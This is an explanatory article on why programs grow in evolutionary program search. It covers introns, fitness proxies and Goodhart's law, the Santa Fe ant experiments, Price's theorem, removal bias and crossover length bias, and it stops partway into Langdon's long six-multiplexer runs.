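# Bloat and proxy gaming in evolutionary program search

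## Programs, fitness functions and proxies

In evolutionary program search, a computer generates a batch of candidate programs, runs and scores each one, builds the next batch from altered copies of the better scorers, and repeats the process. The best-studied form is genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza set out in a 1992 book. Koza's team had already published evolved solutions to 81 problems in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Langdon (2023) recounts in *Jaws 30* that the book was meant to persuade sceptics that a single technique could handle them all.

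The fitness function is the procedure that scores each candidate program. The target is what the designer wants from the program. It is often impractical to measure the target thousands of times, so the fitness function usually measures a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure. Programs tend to grow longer without getting better, which researchers call bloat. Some programs also score well on the proxy but do badly on the target. Whether bloat is another result of a badly chosen score depends on the details of how the search works.

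### One cycle of the search

A run starts with a population of programs, typically hundreds or thousands, that the computer assembles at random from a small set of permitted operations. The computer then runs each program on test cases, which are inputs with known right answers, and records the number of failures or the total error as the program's fitness.

Next the search picks parents. In the most common method, tournament selection, the search draws k programs at random and makes the one with the best score a parent. Only the ranking matters, so the winning margin has no effect. The tournament size k sets how strongly the search favors the best-scoring programs. Suppose the search holds as many tournaments per generation as there are programs. The best program then wins about k of them, and a program that beats a fraction p of the population wins about k × p^(k−1). With k = 7, the best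 program becomes a parent about seven times and the median program about 0.1 times. With k = 2, the best program becomes a parent about twice and the median program about once.

If two programs have the same score, an ordinary tournament picks between them at random, even if one is ten times as long as the other. A designer can change this by adding parsimony pressure, which is any rule that makes selection prefer smaller programs.

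The search then makes children. Mutation alters a randomly chosen part of one parent. Crossover replaces a piece of one parent with a piece copied from another. In classic genetic programming, crossover produces most of the children, often 90% or more, and mutation only a small share. Some recent systems have a language model write the altered program instead. Most crossovers lower the score, but some leave it unchanged. A mutation or crossover that leaves the score unchanged is called a neutral change. The children replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats.

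### Trees and instruction lists

Programs in this field mostly take two forms. One small program, for example, is a function that multiplies its two inputs and returns the product, or zero if the product is negative.

Written as a tree, the function has "maximum" at the root. One branch is a multiplication with the two inputs as its leaves, and the other is the constant 0. The computer evaluates the tree from the leaves up. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. The two branches can differ in size, so the child can be much larger or smaller than either parent.

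The same function can also be written as a list of simple instructions that read and write numbered memory slots, called registers. Evolving programs in this form is called linear genetic programming. Crossover swaps runs of consecutive instructions, and mutation can change an operation, a register or a constant within an instruction.

Every node of a tree passes its value towards the root, so it has at least a formal connection to the output. A line in an instruction list may have no such connection, because it can write to a register that no later line reads.

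### Code that makes no difference

Here is a five-line program for the function above. The inputs arrive in r1 and r2, the output is the final value of r0, and all other registers start at 1. The middle columns show the value each line writes for two pairs of inputs.

| Line | Instruction | Inputs 3 and 2 | Inputs 3 and −2 | Kind of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r3 = r1 − r1 | 0 | 0 | effective |
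| 2 | r0 = r1 + r2 | 5 | 1 | structurally non-effective |
| 3 | r0 = r1 × r2 | 6 | −6 | effective |
| 4 | r0 = r0 + r3 | 6 | −6 | semantically non-effective |
| 5 | r0 = max(r0, r3) | 6 | 0 | effective |

Non-effective code is code whose removal leaves the output unchanged on every test. Lines 2 and 4 both qualify, for different reasons. Line 3 overwrites the result of line 2 before anything reads it. Line 4 does feed into the output, but what it adds is always zero. (Line 1 looks idle too, yet line 5 needs the zero it produces.)

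A static check, which doesn't run the program, can find that line 2 doesn't affect the result. It works backwards through the program and tracks which registers still matter. At the end, only r0 matters. Line 5 writes r0, so it stays, and now r0 and r3 matter. Line 4 also writes r0, so it stays. Line 3 writes r0 from r1 and r2, so r0's earlier value no longer matters, and the registers that do are r1, r2 and r3. Line 2 writes r0, which is not among them, so the check removes it. Line 1 writes r3, so it stays. The check needs only one pass and takes time proportional to the program's length. Many systems remove such lines before running a program and keep the full version for breeding.

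The same check marks line 4 as useful because it tracks only which registers feed which, not the values in them. An analyser that could do a little algebra would catch this line, since r1 − r1 is zero. But evolution can produce a zero in countless ways, and in a language with unrestricted loops no procedure finds every idle line. Another method is to delete lines one at a time, rerun the program, and see whether the outputs change. This can take an extra evaluation per line, and it only shows whether a line matters for the inputs in the test set. If both inputs were positive in every test, line 5 would look idle too, and deleting it would break the program on 3 and −2.

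Mutation also affects the two kinds of line differently. Changing the plus sign in line 2 to a minus doesn't affect the output, but changing r3 to r1 in line 4 changes what the program computes.

The literature has several names for redundant code. *An Analysis of the Influence of Non-effective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) uses "structural introns" for instructions with no connection to the main part of the program, such as line 2. In *Controlling Bloat*, Silva (2008) separates "inviable" code, which cannot affect the score however it is altered, from "unoptimised" code, which contributes to the score but contains redundant elements. She treats this as roughly the same as the division between structural and semantic introns, but the two divisions don't match exactly in trees. A large branch that the program multiplies by zero is inviable by her test, yet the multiplication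 still uses its value, so a check of connections alone would not flag it. The difference between inviable and unoptimised code matters because one proposed explanation of growth is that idle code protects a program from harmful crossover, and only code that can be altered freely protects it in this way.

Researchers noticed redundant code from the start. Silva notes that most of the evolved programs in Koza's 1992 book contained pieces that could be removed without changing the results. Koza limited the depth of the trees that crossover could create, to avoid wasting computing time on enormous programs, and routinely tidied the winning programs by hand at the end of a run. In 1994 Peter Angeline named the redundant segments introns, after the stretches of DNA that do not code for protein. He thought they were useful because they gave crossover places to cut without doing harm, and he warned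 against suppressing something that might be crucial to success. Another early account, by Walter Tackett, held that introns spread by hitchhiking, or sitting next to code that selection favours.

Later evidence on whether introns help is mixed. In Silva's survey, artificial introns generally gave good results in linear genetic programming but usually made the search worse in trees. She also distinguishes growth from bloat, which seems right, since a search that starts from tiny random programs has to lengthen them to make progress, and this growth becomes bloat only once the extra code no longer brings a corresponding improvement in fitness.

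### What the extra code costs

How much bloat hurts depends on what else the search is paying for. A simple model is enough:

search cost = programs evaluated × test cases × (fixed cost per case + instructions run × cost per instruction)

The fixed time covers work that a test case needs regardless of program length, such as loading data or running a simulator. Bloat raises only the last term, instructions run × time per instruction, so its effect depends on that term's share of the bracket, s. If the number of instructions run grows by a factor of g, the evaluation time grows by a factor of 1 + s(g − 1).

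Suppose the search is fitting formulas to a table of numbers. Reading a row takes almost no time, so running the formula's instructions might account for 90% of the evaluation time. If the formulas grow fivefold, each evaluation takes 4.6 times as long, and the search can try only about 22% as many programs in the same time. If each program is instead a short rule inside a slow simulation, and its instructions take up 1% of the time, the same growth lengthens each evaluation by a barely noticeable 4%.

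The number of instructions a program runs can differ a good deal from its length. Lines that the static check strips out and branches that the program never takes don't run at all, while a useless line inside a loop runs on every pass. The model also leaves out the memory and copying that long programs need, which Silva counts among the ways bloat can exhaust a computer's resources.

### From the target to the proxy

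The other terms in the formula explain why designers resort to proxies. A search may score a million programs, and if each full evaluation takes an hour on one machine, that is more than a century of computing. There are a few usual ways out:

- Use fewer test cases. The second factor shrinks, and the score no longer registers what the program does on the cases left out.
- Use smaller data, or a smaller version of the task. The cost per case falls. Behaviour that appears only at full size goes unmeasured.
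- Train for a shorter time, where the program is part of a system that learns. If the program itself runs at every training step, this cuts both terms in the bracket. It also favours programs that learn fast early over those that end up better.
- Fit a model, called a surrogate, to the scores of past programs, and use its predictions in place of most full evaluations. The search then pays for far fewer of them, but it inherits the errors of the model.

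A fitness function can also leave out part of the target. Designers usually care how long a program takes to run, but a score that counts passed tests doesn't measure this, so extra instructions don't in themselves lower the score.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the measure. In program search, a high score reached under strong selection can therefore be weaker evidence of a good program than the same score in a program picked at random. The law has several variants, which involve different mechanisms.

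A search can also fail when its score is accurate. *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, by Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, gives the example of the six-bit multiplexer, a standard exercise in which a program receives two address bits and four data bits and must return the data bit that the address selects. There are only 64 possible inputs, so the search can test them all and the score measures correctness directly. But there are 2^64 possible patterns of output, and the fitness function reduces each one to a whole number from 0 to 64. About 490 trillion different patterns share a score of 48. Two programs that each get 48 cases right can fail on entirely different cases, but selection based on this score cannot distinguish them.

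Krawiec and colleagues argue that such a score often guides the search badly. Some tests are easier than others, so the population tends to fill with programs that pass the easy ones but may be far from a full solution. The researchers are promoting their own method, which also uses the intermediate results inside each program, so they can be expected to stress the ordinary score's weaknesses. Still, adding up test results necessarily loses information. A search that stalls at 48 for this reason is not an example of proxy gaming, because a program that scored 60 really would be correct more often. The score just gives little help in finding such a program.

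## The artificial ant: growth under selection without crossover

If idle code spreads because it protects programs from crossover, programs should stop growing in a search without crossover. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli tested this prediction in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), using a search in which mutation was the only source of new code. The programs still grew. Langdon and Poli traced the growth to selection, and their explanation depends mostly on how many possible programs there are of each length.

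### The task and its score

The search evolves a control program for a simulated ant. The ant walks on a grid of 32 × 32 squares, where 89 pellets of food lie along a twisting path, the Santa Fe trail. The edges of the grid wrap around, so an ant that walks off one side reappears on the opposite side. Each program is a tree with six possible kinds of node:

- Move, Left and Right are the leaves. Move takes the ant one square forward, and the other two turn it on the spot.
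- IfFoodAhead has two branches. It runs the first if there is food in the square in front of the ant and the second if there isn't.
- Prog2 and Prog3 run two or three branches in order.

The computer runs the program repeatedly until a time limit, and the fitness is the number of pellets the ant has eaten. With the program IfFoodAhead(Move, Right), the ant moves forward if there is food directly ahead and otherwise turns right. It can follow the trail around corners, but at the first gap it spins on the spot until time runs out. According to a 2004 tutorial by Langdon, the shortest programs that lead the ant to every pellet have 11 nodes, and there are 12 such programs.

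Idle code arises easily in this language. In IfFoodAhead(IfFoodAhead(Move, X), Right), the inner test runs only when there is food ahead, so it always leads to Move and never to X. The ant behaves the same whether X is a single leaf or a branch of a thousand nodes.

Langdon and Poli wanted an ant that eats the food on this trail, and the search scores each ant by how much of that food it eats, without using a smaller trial or an estimate. Langdon warns that the wrap-around edges and the time limit give some "dumb" programs a high score, presumably because an ant that wanders widely will run into food. That would be a problem for someone who wanted an ant that could follow any trail, but it doesn't explain why programs would get longer, since length plays no part in the score.

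### Selection on and off

Langdon and Poli compared runs with ordinary selection against runs in which fitness had no influence on which programs became parents. They found that the tendency to grow came from selection. Without this comparison, mutation alone could have explained the growth, for instance by inserting larger branches than it removed.

Walter Tackett had reached a similar conclusion in 1994. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), he found that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that bloat did not occur when the search made no use of fitness.

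Removing crossover also didn't make the ant problem harder. Langdon's tutorial compares methods by effort, an estimate of how many programs a search must try to solve the problem reliably. It lists about 426,000 for mutation alone and 450,000 for genetic programming with crossover. So the growth in the mutation runs can't be explained by mutation being a weaker search method.

### From a stalled score to longer programs

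Langdon and Poli's argument has four steps:

1. After some early progress, improvements become rare. Most of the children that survive selection merely match a score that the population already has.
2. Many different programs have that score, because there are many ways to write the same behaviour, and they can have almost any length above some minimum.
3. Far more of these programs are long than short.
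4. A search with no preference about length therefore comes across the long ones more often, and the average length drifts upwards.

These steps require only that the score stays fixed, that it takes a limited number of values and that programs can vary in length, so they apply even when the score is correct.

Good evidence supports the first step in the ant problem. Langdon examined about 889 million ant programs and, for some of them, looked at the neighbours, which are programs of the same size and shape that differ by one node. Many programs with middling scores had no better neighbour. The 11-node solutions eat all 89 pellets, but none of their neighbours ate more than 36 and most ate fewer than 24, so a search that improves by small changes gets almost no indication that it is close to a solution.

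Neighbours with the same score, however, are plentiful, and Langdon found that their number rises by about 1.5 for each node of length. Each node can add at most two neighbours, because a leaf has only two alternatives, IfFoodAhead and Prog2 can only replace each other, and Prog3 has no alternative with three branches. So most of the extra neighbours that a longer program has are neutral.

### Counting equivalent programs

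To illustrate the third step, suppose that three instructions in a fixed order solve the problem, and that the language also has four other instructions that never have any effect. A working program of length L then consists of the three core instructions with L − 3 idle ones placed before, between or after them. There are L(L − 1)(L − 2)/6 ways to choose the positions of the core instructions, and 4^(L−3) ways to fill the remaining positions.

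| Length | Positions for the core | Ways to fill the rest | Equivalent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 6 | 20 | 64 | 1,280 |

All 1,457 of these programs do exactly the same thing, and 88% of them have the maximum length of six. A search that picked one at random would very probably pick a long one, even though they all score the same.

For simplicity, the example assumes that idle instructions are harmless anywhere in a program, that there is only one core, and that the search is equally likely to find any working program. Real mutation starts from a parent and usually keeps most of it, so a search can't jump straight to the most common length. Ant programs are also trees, which are counted differently.

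A more serious gap is that the number of useless programs also grows with length. If the language had only these seven instructions, there would be 7^L programs of length L. The working share would rise from 0.3% at length three to 1.1% at length six, stay level at seven and then decline. It would decline because the example treats a program with a spare core instruction as broken, though many such programs would still work in practice. Finding out how the share changes in a real language requires measuring it.

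### How the share of good programs changes with length

Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, made such measurements on programs that compute true-or-false functions. They built trees from the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. Three inputs allow 256 possible functions, and they measured how often random trees compute each one. They checked every tree of up to 13 nodes and sampled 10 million random trees per length at larger sizes.

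Each function requires a tree of at least a certain size. Above that size, the share of trees that compute the function rises quickly, then settles at a value that hardly depends on length. Easy functions are unusually common among very small trees, so their share falls to its steady value as trees grow. The scores of programs with six inputs followed the same pattern, even on the notoriously hard even-6 parity problem, in which a program must determine whether an even number of its inputs are true. About 90% of random programs got exactly half of the problem's 64 cases right.

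If the share of programs at each score is steady and the total number of programs grows exponentially, the number at each score grows exponentially too. Langdon and Poli had by then seen this on 261 problems, including the ant, but they say this doesn't prove it holds in general. They also found exceptions in their own data, where trees whose branches all have the same depth have a different distribution of scores.

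The figures for the ant show both how strong and how rough the pattern is. Langdon's tutorial gives about 4.2 × 10^35 possible ant programs with 50 nodes, 7.5 × 10^73 with 100 and 9.4 × 10^768 with 1,000, so each extra node multiplies the number by nearly six. It also lists the effort that purely random search needs at several lengths:

| Length of the random programs | Effort |
|---|---|
| 18 | 400,000 |
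| 25 | 1,200,000 |
| 50 | 2,700,000 |
| 500 | 4,700,000 |

The effort of random search is inversely proportional to the share of solutions, so this share falls about twelvefold between 18 and 500 nodes. Most of the fall comes before 50 nodes. From there to 500, the share falls by less than half, while the number of programs increases by more than 300 orders of magnitude. A twelvefold change in the share makes no practical difference to the counting argument.

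Langdon proved that the outputs of random linear programs, which are lists of instructions, approach a fixed distribution as the programs get longer, although some types of computer need exponentially long programs to reach it. But if the instructions can overwrite the inputs, long random programs gradually lose the information they started with, and almost all of them end up returning a constant. The share of useful programs then tends to zero. Preventing the inputs from being overwritten makes linear programs behave more like trees.

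### Price's theorem

The counting argument explains why long versions are common. Price's theorem, which George Price published in 1970 as a result about genes, gives the amount by which selection changes the average length from one generation to the next:

expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness

The covariance, Cov, is positive if longer programs tend to have higher fitness and negative if shorter ones do. The result assumes that fitness is the number of children a program gets, or a score proportional to it, and that mutation and crossover have no size bias, so children are on average as long as their parents. It gives the expected change, and the actual change in any one generation may be higher or lower by chance.

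If four programs have lengths 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness 1, 2, 2 and 3, their mean length is 25 and their mean fitness is 2.

| Length | Fitness | Length − 25 | Fitness − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −15 | −1 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

The covariance is the average of these products, 7.5. Dividing it by the mean fitness gives an expected growth of 3.75, so the next generation should have a mean length of 28.75. Weighting the four programs' lengths by their shares of the children (1/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 3/8) also gives a mean of 28.75.

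With tournament selection, a program's expected number of children is not proportional to its raw score. Langdon gives an approximate version for large populations that replaces fitness with the number of tournaments a program can expect to win, given its rank. The four programs in the example are too few for that approximation, but the odds can be calculated directly. Expected growth rises from 5.6 with tournaments of two to 13.0 with tournaments of seven, because the longest program also has the best score and wins 87% of the larger tournaments. This fits Tackett's finding that stronger selection brings faster growth.

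The theorem also predicts zero expected growth when selection is off, because every program then has the same chance of becoming a parent and the covariance between length and number of children is zero on average. The same is true if every program has the same score. Langdon compared the prediction with the change in size over 50 runs of a different problem, polynomial fitting, with crossover. He reports that the covariance gave the change in mean size from one generation to the next.

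What the theorem can't explain is why length and fitness are correlated in the first place. In an ant population that has stopped improving, the longer programs needn't be any better at finding food than the best short ones. The correlation can also come from the bottom of the ranking. If the children that mutation has damaged tend to be short, then removing them raises the average length, even though the best score stays where it was. (Researchers have since used the theorem to work out how large a size penalty has to be to stop growth.)

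### Length drift and accurate copying

Langdon tried to separate the causes of program growth by applying hill climbing and simulated annealing to the same ant problem. Both methods work on one program at a time. Hill climbing makes a changed copy of the program and compares their scores to decide whether to keep the copy. Simulated annealing does much the same, but it sometimes accepts a worse copy, and becomes less likely to do so as the run goes on. Neither method has a population in which different programs compete to leave the most descendants.

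Langdon (1998) ran both methods, with two versions of hill climbing, alongside a population search, and tried each with two kinds of mutation. Both kinds replace a random branch with a newly generated one. The length-neutral kind makes the new branch between 50% and 150% of the size of the old one. The other kind gives it the size of another branch in the same program. Langdon calls this second kind unbiased because it does not favour programs by length, and it reaches long programs more often only because there are more of them.

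| Search method | Unbiased mutation | Length-neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing, both versions | growth | no growth |
| Simulated annealing | growth | no growth |
| Population | growth | growth |

Programs grew under hill climbing and annealing only with the unbiased mutation, as the counting argument predicts. This result also shows that the fourth step depends on how the search generates its candidates. The greater number of long programs affects a search only if it samples them in proportion to their number.

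But populations grew with both kinds of mutation, so length drift can't be the whole explanation. Langdon concluded that competition favours longer programs because they can usually reproduce more accurately. Suppose two programs have the same score and each relies on three essential instructions, but one has 10 instructions and the other has 30. If mutation changes one instruction at random, and a change to an essential one is always fatal, then 70% of the short program's children survive intact and 90% of the long one's do. The ratio of long to short programs therefore grows by a factor of 9/7 each generation, and after ten generations it is about twelve times its starting value. This advantage appears only in populations, because a single hill climber has no competing lineages.

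The ants didn't need the extra length to succeed. Strict hill climbing with length-neutral mutation required an effort of about 186,000, well under half that of genetic programming with crossover.

Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes to bloat. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the explanation that idle code protects programs and found it incomplete. They attributed bloat primarily to how fitness is distributed over the space of possible programs, and they built new genetic operators that caused considerably less bloat. This view is hard to reconcile with giving copying accuracy only a minor role, since Langdon's populations kept growing after he switched to length-neutral mutation. Later experiments with crossover challenged the drift explanation more directly.

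## Crossover experiments that test the explanations of growth

Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, compared three explanations of growth: protection, removal bias and drift. Under drift, the counting argument from the ant experiments, a search that has stopped improving wanders towards long programs because there are more of them than short ones. Soule and Heckendorn concluded that their results supported removal bias and seemed to refute drift.

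Much of the evidence about why trees grow comes from modified versions of crossover. Researchers change the operator to disable one suspected cause, then check whether the trees still grow. Terence Soule and James Foster began these experiments in the 1990s, and other researchers have disputed their interpretation of the results ever since.

### Protection

The protection explanation extends the copying advantage of the longer ant programs to crossover. A cut inside idle code does no harm, so programs with a lot of idle code have more children with their essential code intact, and idle code gradually fills the population. This argument depends on crossover cutting each parent once, regardless of its length. If each node had its own chance of being cut, a longer program would be cut more often, and its essential code would be no safer.

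If protection causes growth, then growth should stop when damaged children no longer put their parents at a disadvantage. Soule and Foster built a crossover that removes this disadvantage by keeping a child only if it scores strictly better than its parents, and otherwise putting the parents back into the population. *Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming* (Silva and Costa, 2009) reports that trees grew far less with this operator than with standard crossover.

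Sean Luke objected that such a search spends much of its time copying parents, so it may only be delaying growth. Average fitness did improve more slowly under the strict rule than under a looser version, which partly supports his objection. But it improved faster than under standard crossover, which produced much more growth, so the search under the strict rule can't simply have been stuck.

The looser version also keeps children that merely match their parents. Parents still lose nothing when a child is damaged, so the protection explanation again predicts little growth. But the trees grew substantially, if less than with standard crossover. In his doctoral thesis, which used three test problems from very different fields, Soule concluded that protection definitely causes some growth but can't explain all of it.

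Soule and Heckendorn later found more evidence for protection by using mutations that swap a single node for another of the same kind. These mutations do damage without lengthening the tree, yet more of them led to more growth. Other results are evidence against protection. Walter Tackett tried a less destructive method called brood recombination, which makes several children from each pair of parents and keeps the best. His programs grew just as much. In linear genetic programming, where researchers had developed most of the theory of protection, Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf traced growth mainly to neutral crossovers rather than destructive ones.

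### Removal bias in a nine-node tree

*Removal Bias* (Soule and Foster, 1998) proposes a second cause for the growth that protection does not explain. Crossover can remove a piece of code harmlessly only if the piece fits inside an idle branch, but the piece it inserts there can be any size.

Take the formula x + 0 × (y − (x + y)), which always returns x. As a tree it has nine nodes, and crossover can replace the branch that starts at any of them:

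| Start of the branch | Depth | Nodes removed | Effect of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| + (the root) | 0 | 9 | harmful |
| x | 1 | 1 | harmful |
| × | 1 | 7 | harmful |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | harmful |
| − | 2 | 5 | none |
| y | 3 | 1 | none |
| + | 3 | 3 | none |
| x | 4 | 1 | none |
| y | 4 | 1 | none |

The five nodes from the minus sign down are inviable because the program multiplies their result by zero. The whole multiplication branch also adds nothing to the output, but it is only unoptimised, because replacing it with a random branch would usually change the output. For simplicity, the table counts every replacement outside the inviable part as harmful, although some might not be.

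Suppose the other parent has the same mix of branch sizes, so that the inserted branch has 29/9, or about 3.2, nodes on average. The five harmless cuts remove 2.2 nodes on average, so an undamaged child is about one node larger than its parent. The four harmful cuts remove 4.5 nodes on average, so a damaged child is about 1.3 nodes smaller. Over all nine cuts these changes cancel out, so crossover alone doesn't change the average size. The trees grow only because selection discards the damaged children, which tend to be smaller.

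Replacing the whole inviable branch with a single leaf removes four nodes, the largest harmless reduction possible in this tree. Harmless growth has no such limit. For example, replacing the branch with one of 100 nodes adds 95 nodes. It also raises the share of safe places to cut from 5 in 9 to 100 in 104, so removal bias builds up the idle code that protection depends on.

Soule and Heckendorn looked for this asymmetry in evolving populations by comparing the damage from each crossover with the sizes of the removed and inserted branches. Crossovers that removed larger branches did more damage, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. Soule's thesis also reports that removal bias produces enough growth to account for the growth that protection does not explain.

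### Whether the results refute drift

The measurements are good evidence that the asymmetry exists. They are weaker evidence against drift, because drift and removal bias predict the same outcome for each version of crossover that Soule tried:

| Children the search keeps | Protection predicts growth | Removal bias predicts growth | Drift predicts growth | Growth observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (standard crossover) | yes | yes | yes | most |
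| Equal or better | no | yes | yes | substantial |
| Strictly better | no | no | no | little |

The strict rule rejects every child that is only as good as its parents. Removal bias works through those children, but so does drift, because a population can't move among equally good programs if the search never accepts an equally good child.

The results from Langdon's hill climbers on the ant problem are ambiguous in the same way. The hill climbers grew under unbiased mutation but not under length-neutral mutation. Drift predicts this, but so does removal bias, since the nine-node tree gains about one node per harmless change under unbiased mutation and none on average under length-neutral mutation.

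In *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, Langdon restricted crossover in a similar way, using the size of the removed branch to guide the choice of the inserted one. Trees grew considerably less, and the search performed no worse. The restriction removes the asymmetry but also prevents jumps to much longer programs, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

A defender of drift can also reply that the two explanations are compatible. Any branch can fill the inviable part of the nine-node tree, and far more branches are large than small, so most programs that return x in this way are long. Removal bias describes the steps by which a population reaches these long programs. Drift is also more general, because it isn't limited to trees. I think this reply mostly answers the claim that drift has been refuted, but drift then gets little support from the result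 that occurred, because it is compatible with either result.

Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, still found no consensus on the cause of bloat ten years after Soule and Heckendorn's paper.

### Growth without cuts in inviable code

In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) tested protection differently, using a program that identified the inviable code in each tree and marked it so that crossover could not cut there. In the nine-node tree, this rules out the harmless cuts, so extra inviable code no longer makes a parent's children safer. If protection were the main cause of growth, the trees should have grown less, but Luke reports that they grew more. He argued that the usual account reverses cause and effect, and that inviable code accumulates because trees get bigger.

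The result also counts against removal bias in its original form, which depends on cuts inside inviable branches. Redundant code may still matter, however. Silva and Costa note that the amount of inviable code fell significantly in these runs, while unoptimised code kept the trees growing.

Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on idle code:

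1. The deeper a change is in a tree, the less it tends to affect the score.
2. When most changes are harmful, the children that survive are mostly those with deep changes.
3. Deep cuts remove small branches, while the inserted branches are of ordinary size, so the surviving children tend to be larger than their parents.
4. Large trees have more deep nodes, which gives them an advantage as parents.

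In the nine-node tree, the average branch shrinks with depth, from nine nodes at the root to four, three, two and one at successive depths.

A tree of AND and OR operations shows why deep changes can have little effect even when every leaf matters. Suppose a mutation flips one leaf from true to false. An AND passes the change upwards only if its other input is true, and an OR only if its other input is false. If the other input is equally likely to be true or false, the change has a one in two chance of passing each operation. From five levels down, it reaches the root in about one test case in 32. The leaf still decides the answer in those cases, so it isn't idle, but changing it does little damage.

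Soule and Heckendorn's measurements fit this explanation and removal bias equally well, because small branches tend to lie deep in the tree. Another finding in Soule's thesis, that sparser trees grow faster, also fits this explanation, because a sparse tree is deeper than a bushy one with the same number of nodes. Separating the effect of depth from that of size would require comparing large and small removals at the same depth.

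### Crossover length bias

The newest of the four mechanisms starts from the mix of tree sizes that crossover produces. When two parents swap branches, one child gains the nodes that the other loses, so the average size stays the same but the spread of sizes changes. For example, if one nine-node tree is swapped whole for a single leaf of another nine-node tree, the children have one node and 17 nodes. After many rounds of crossover, the population has many tiny trees and a few very big ones.

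Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out the mix that crossover approaches when there is no selection. For trees in which every operation takes two inputs, the formula is:

share of trees with n operations = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)^(n+1) × p^n

A tree with n operations has 2n + 1 nodes. C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n + 1, and p depends on the average size at the start. If the trees start with an average of 15 nodes, p is about 0.358, and the formula gives these shares:

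| Nodes in the tree | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 7 | 7.7% |
| 9 or more | 52.0% |

The average is still 15, but the most common tree is a single leaf, which can rarely solve a problem. If selection discards only the single leaves, the average of the remaining trees is about 18. If it discards all trees with up to seven nodes, the average is almost 26. Crossover then makes more tiny trees, selection discards those too, and the average keeps rising.

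Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, checked the prediction in 20 runs of 500 generations, each with 100,000 trees. The tree sizes matched the formula closely, and the average size went from 15.0 nodes to 14.5. In a separate test with the ant's operations, also without selection, nearly all the programs in generation 200 repeated earlier ones, because there are few different short programs.

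The explanation predicts that size limits, the usual remedy for bloat, should speed up growth at least until trees reach the limit. Dignum and Poli found that a limit makes crossover produce even more short trees, so selection should push the population towards longer trees faster. On a parity problem, the most common tree size was larger under tighter limits for the first 10 to 15 generations. They suggest introducing a limit only once the average size passes some threshold. Silva and Costa mention a more direct test, in which populations that started with the predicted mix of sizes bloated more easily than populations that started in the usual ways.

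Dignum and Poli also gave every program the same fitness, so there was no task to solve, and barred any program that had appeared before from becoming a parent. Since most repeats were short, this mainly excluded short programs, and the average size rose. It rose considerably even when a program could appear 200 times before being barred. The experiment shows that discarding the short programs crossover produces is enough to cause growth. It doesn't show how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from this, and this mechanism can't explain the growth of the ants that evolved by mutation alone.

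### Reducing trees to the code that matters

In *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, Wolfgang Banzhaf and Illya Bakurov measured how much of an evolved tree affects its behaviour. They evolved formulas to fit five real-world datasets, with no limit on tree depth, and reduced each tree to its phenotype, the part that determines its output. They did not return the reduced trees to the population, so the reduction did not affect the search.

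The method records the output of every branch on all the training examples. Among branches whose outputs are identical up to rounding, it replaces the largest with the smallest in the same tree, and it repeats this until no such pairs remain. In the nine-node tree, the root always gives the same output as the leaf x, so the method reduces the whole tree to that leaf. It can therefore find semantically non-effective code. But it can only use replacements that already exist in the tree, so some redundancy may remain. Branches that agree on the training examples may also differ on new data.

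Phenotypes were on average a third to half the size of the full trees, so half to two thirds of the code was redundant. The phenotypes also grew during the runs, though much more slowly than the full trees. Some of their growth was probably useful, since the formulas' errors were falling at the same time.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also report reductions of 10 to 20 times, but these come from a looser version of the method, which changes what the program computes by merging branches whose outputs are only similar. This version removed almost all the progress the search had made when it was applied to the best program of each generation. In one example, it reduced a formula to a single node of little use. The larger figure therefore doesn't measure how much code was idle.

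The experiments also compared 80% crossover and 20% mutation with the reverse, using 30 runs of 100 trees over 100 generations for each setting. Banzhaf and Bakurov expected more bloat with more crossover, but the trees grew larger with more mutation. This is evidence against crossover length bias as the main cause of growth in these runs. They concluded that mutation was the more destructive operator and that the trees had grown as protection against it, which agrees with Soule and Heckendorn's results for single-node mutation. The comparison is less clear, though, because the mutation used here inserts whole new branches. If those were larger than the branches they replaced, the trees would have grown faster even if size gave no protection. A run without selection would have tested this.

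## The six-multiplexer runs: growth over a hundred thousand generations

Few experiments on bloat had run for more than a few hundred generations, so it was unclear whether programs ever stop growing. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved populations for up to 100,000 generations. The programs kept growing even after all of them had a perfect score. In the longest runs, program size eventually stopped growing steadily and instead rose and fell by large amounts.

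### A perfect score at generation 312

The task was the six-bit multiplexer, scored on all 64 inputs, so a program with a score of 64 was correct. Programs were trees that combined the six inputs with AND, OR, NAND and NOR (the last two give the opposite of AND and OR). Each population had 500 programs, tournaments of seven chose both parents, and crossover produced every child. The only size limit was a million nodes, and a run stopped when a crossover reached it.

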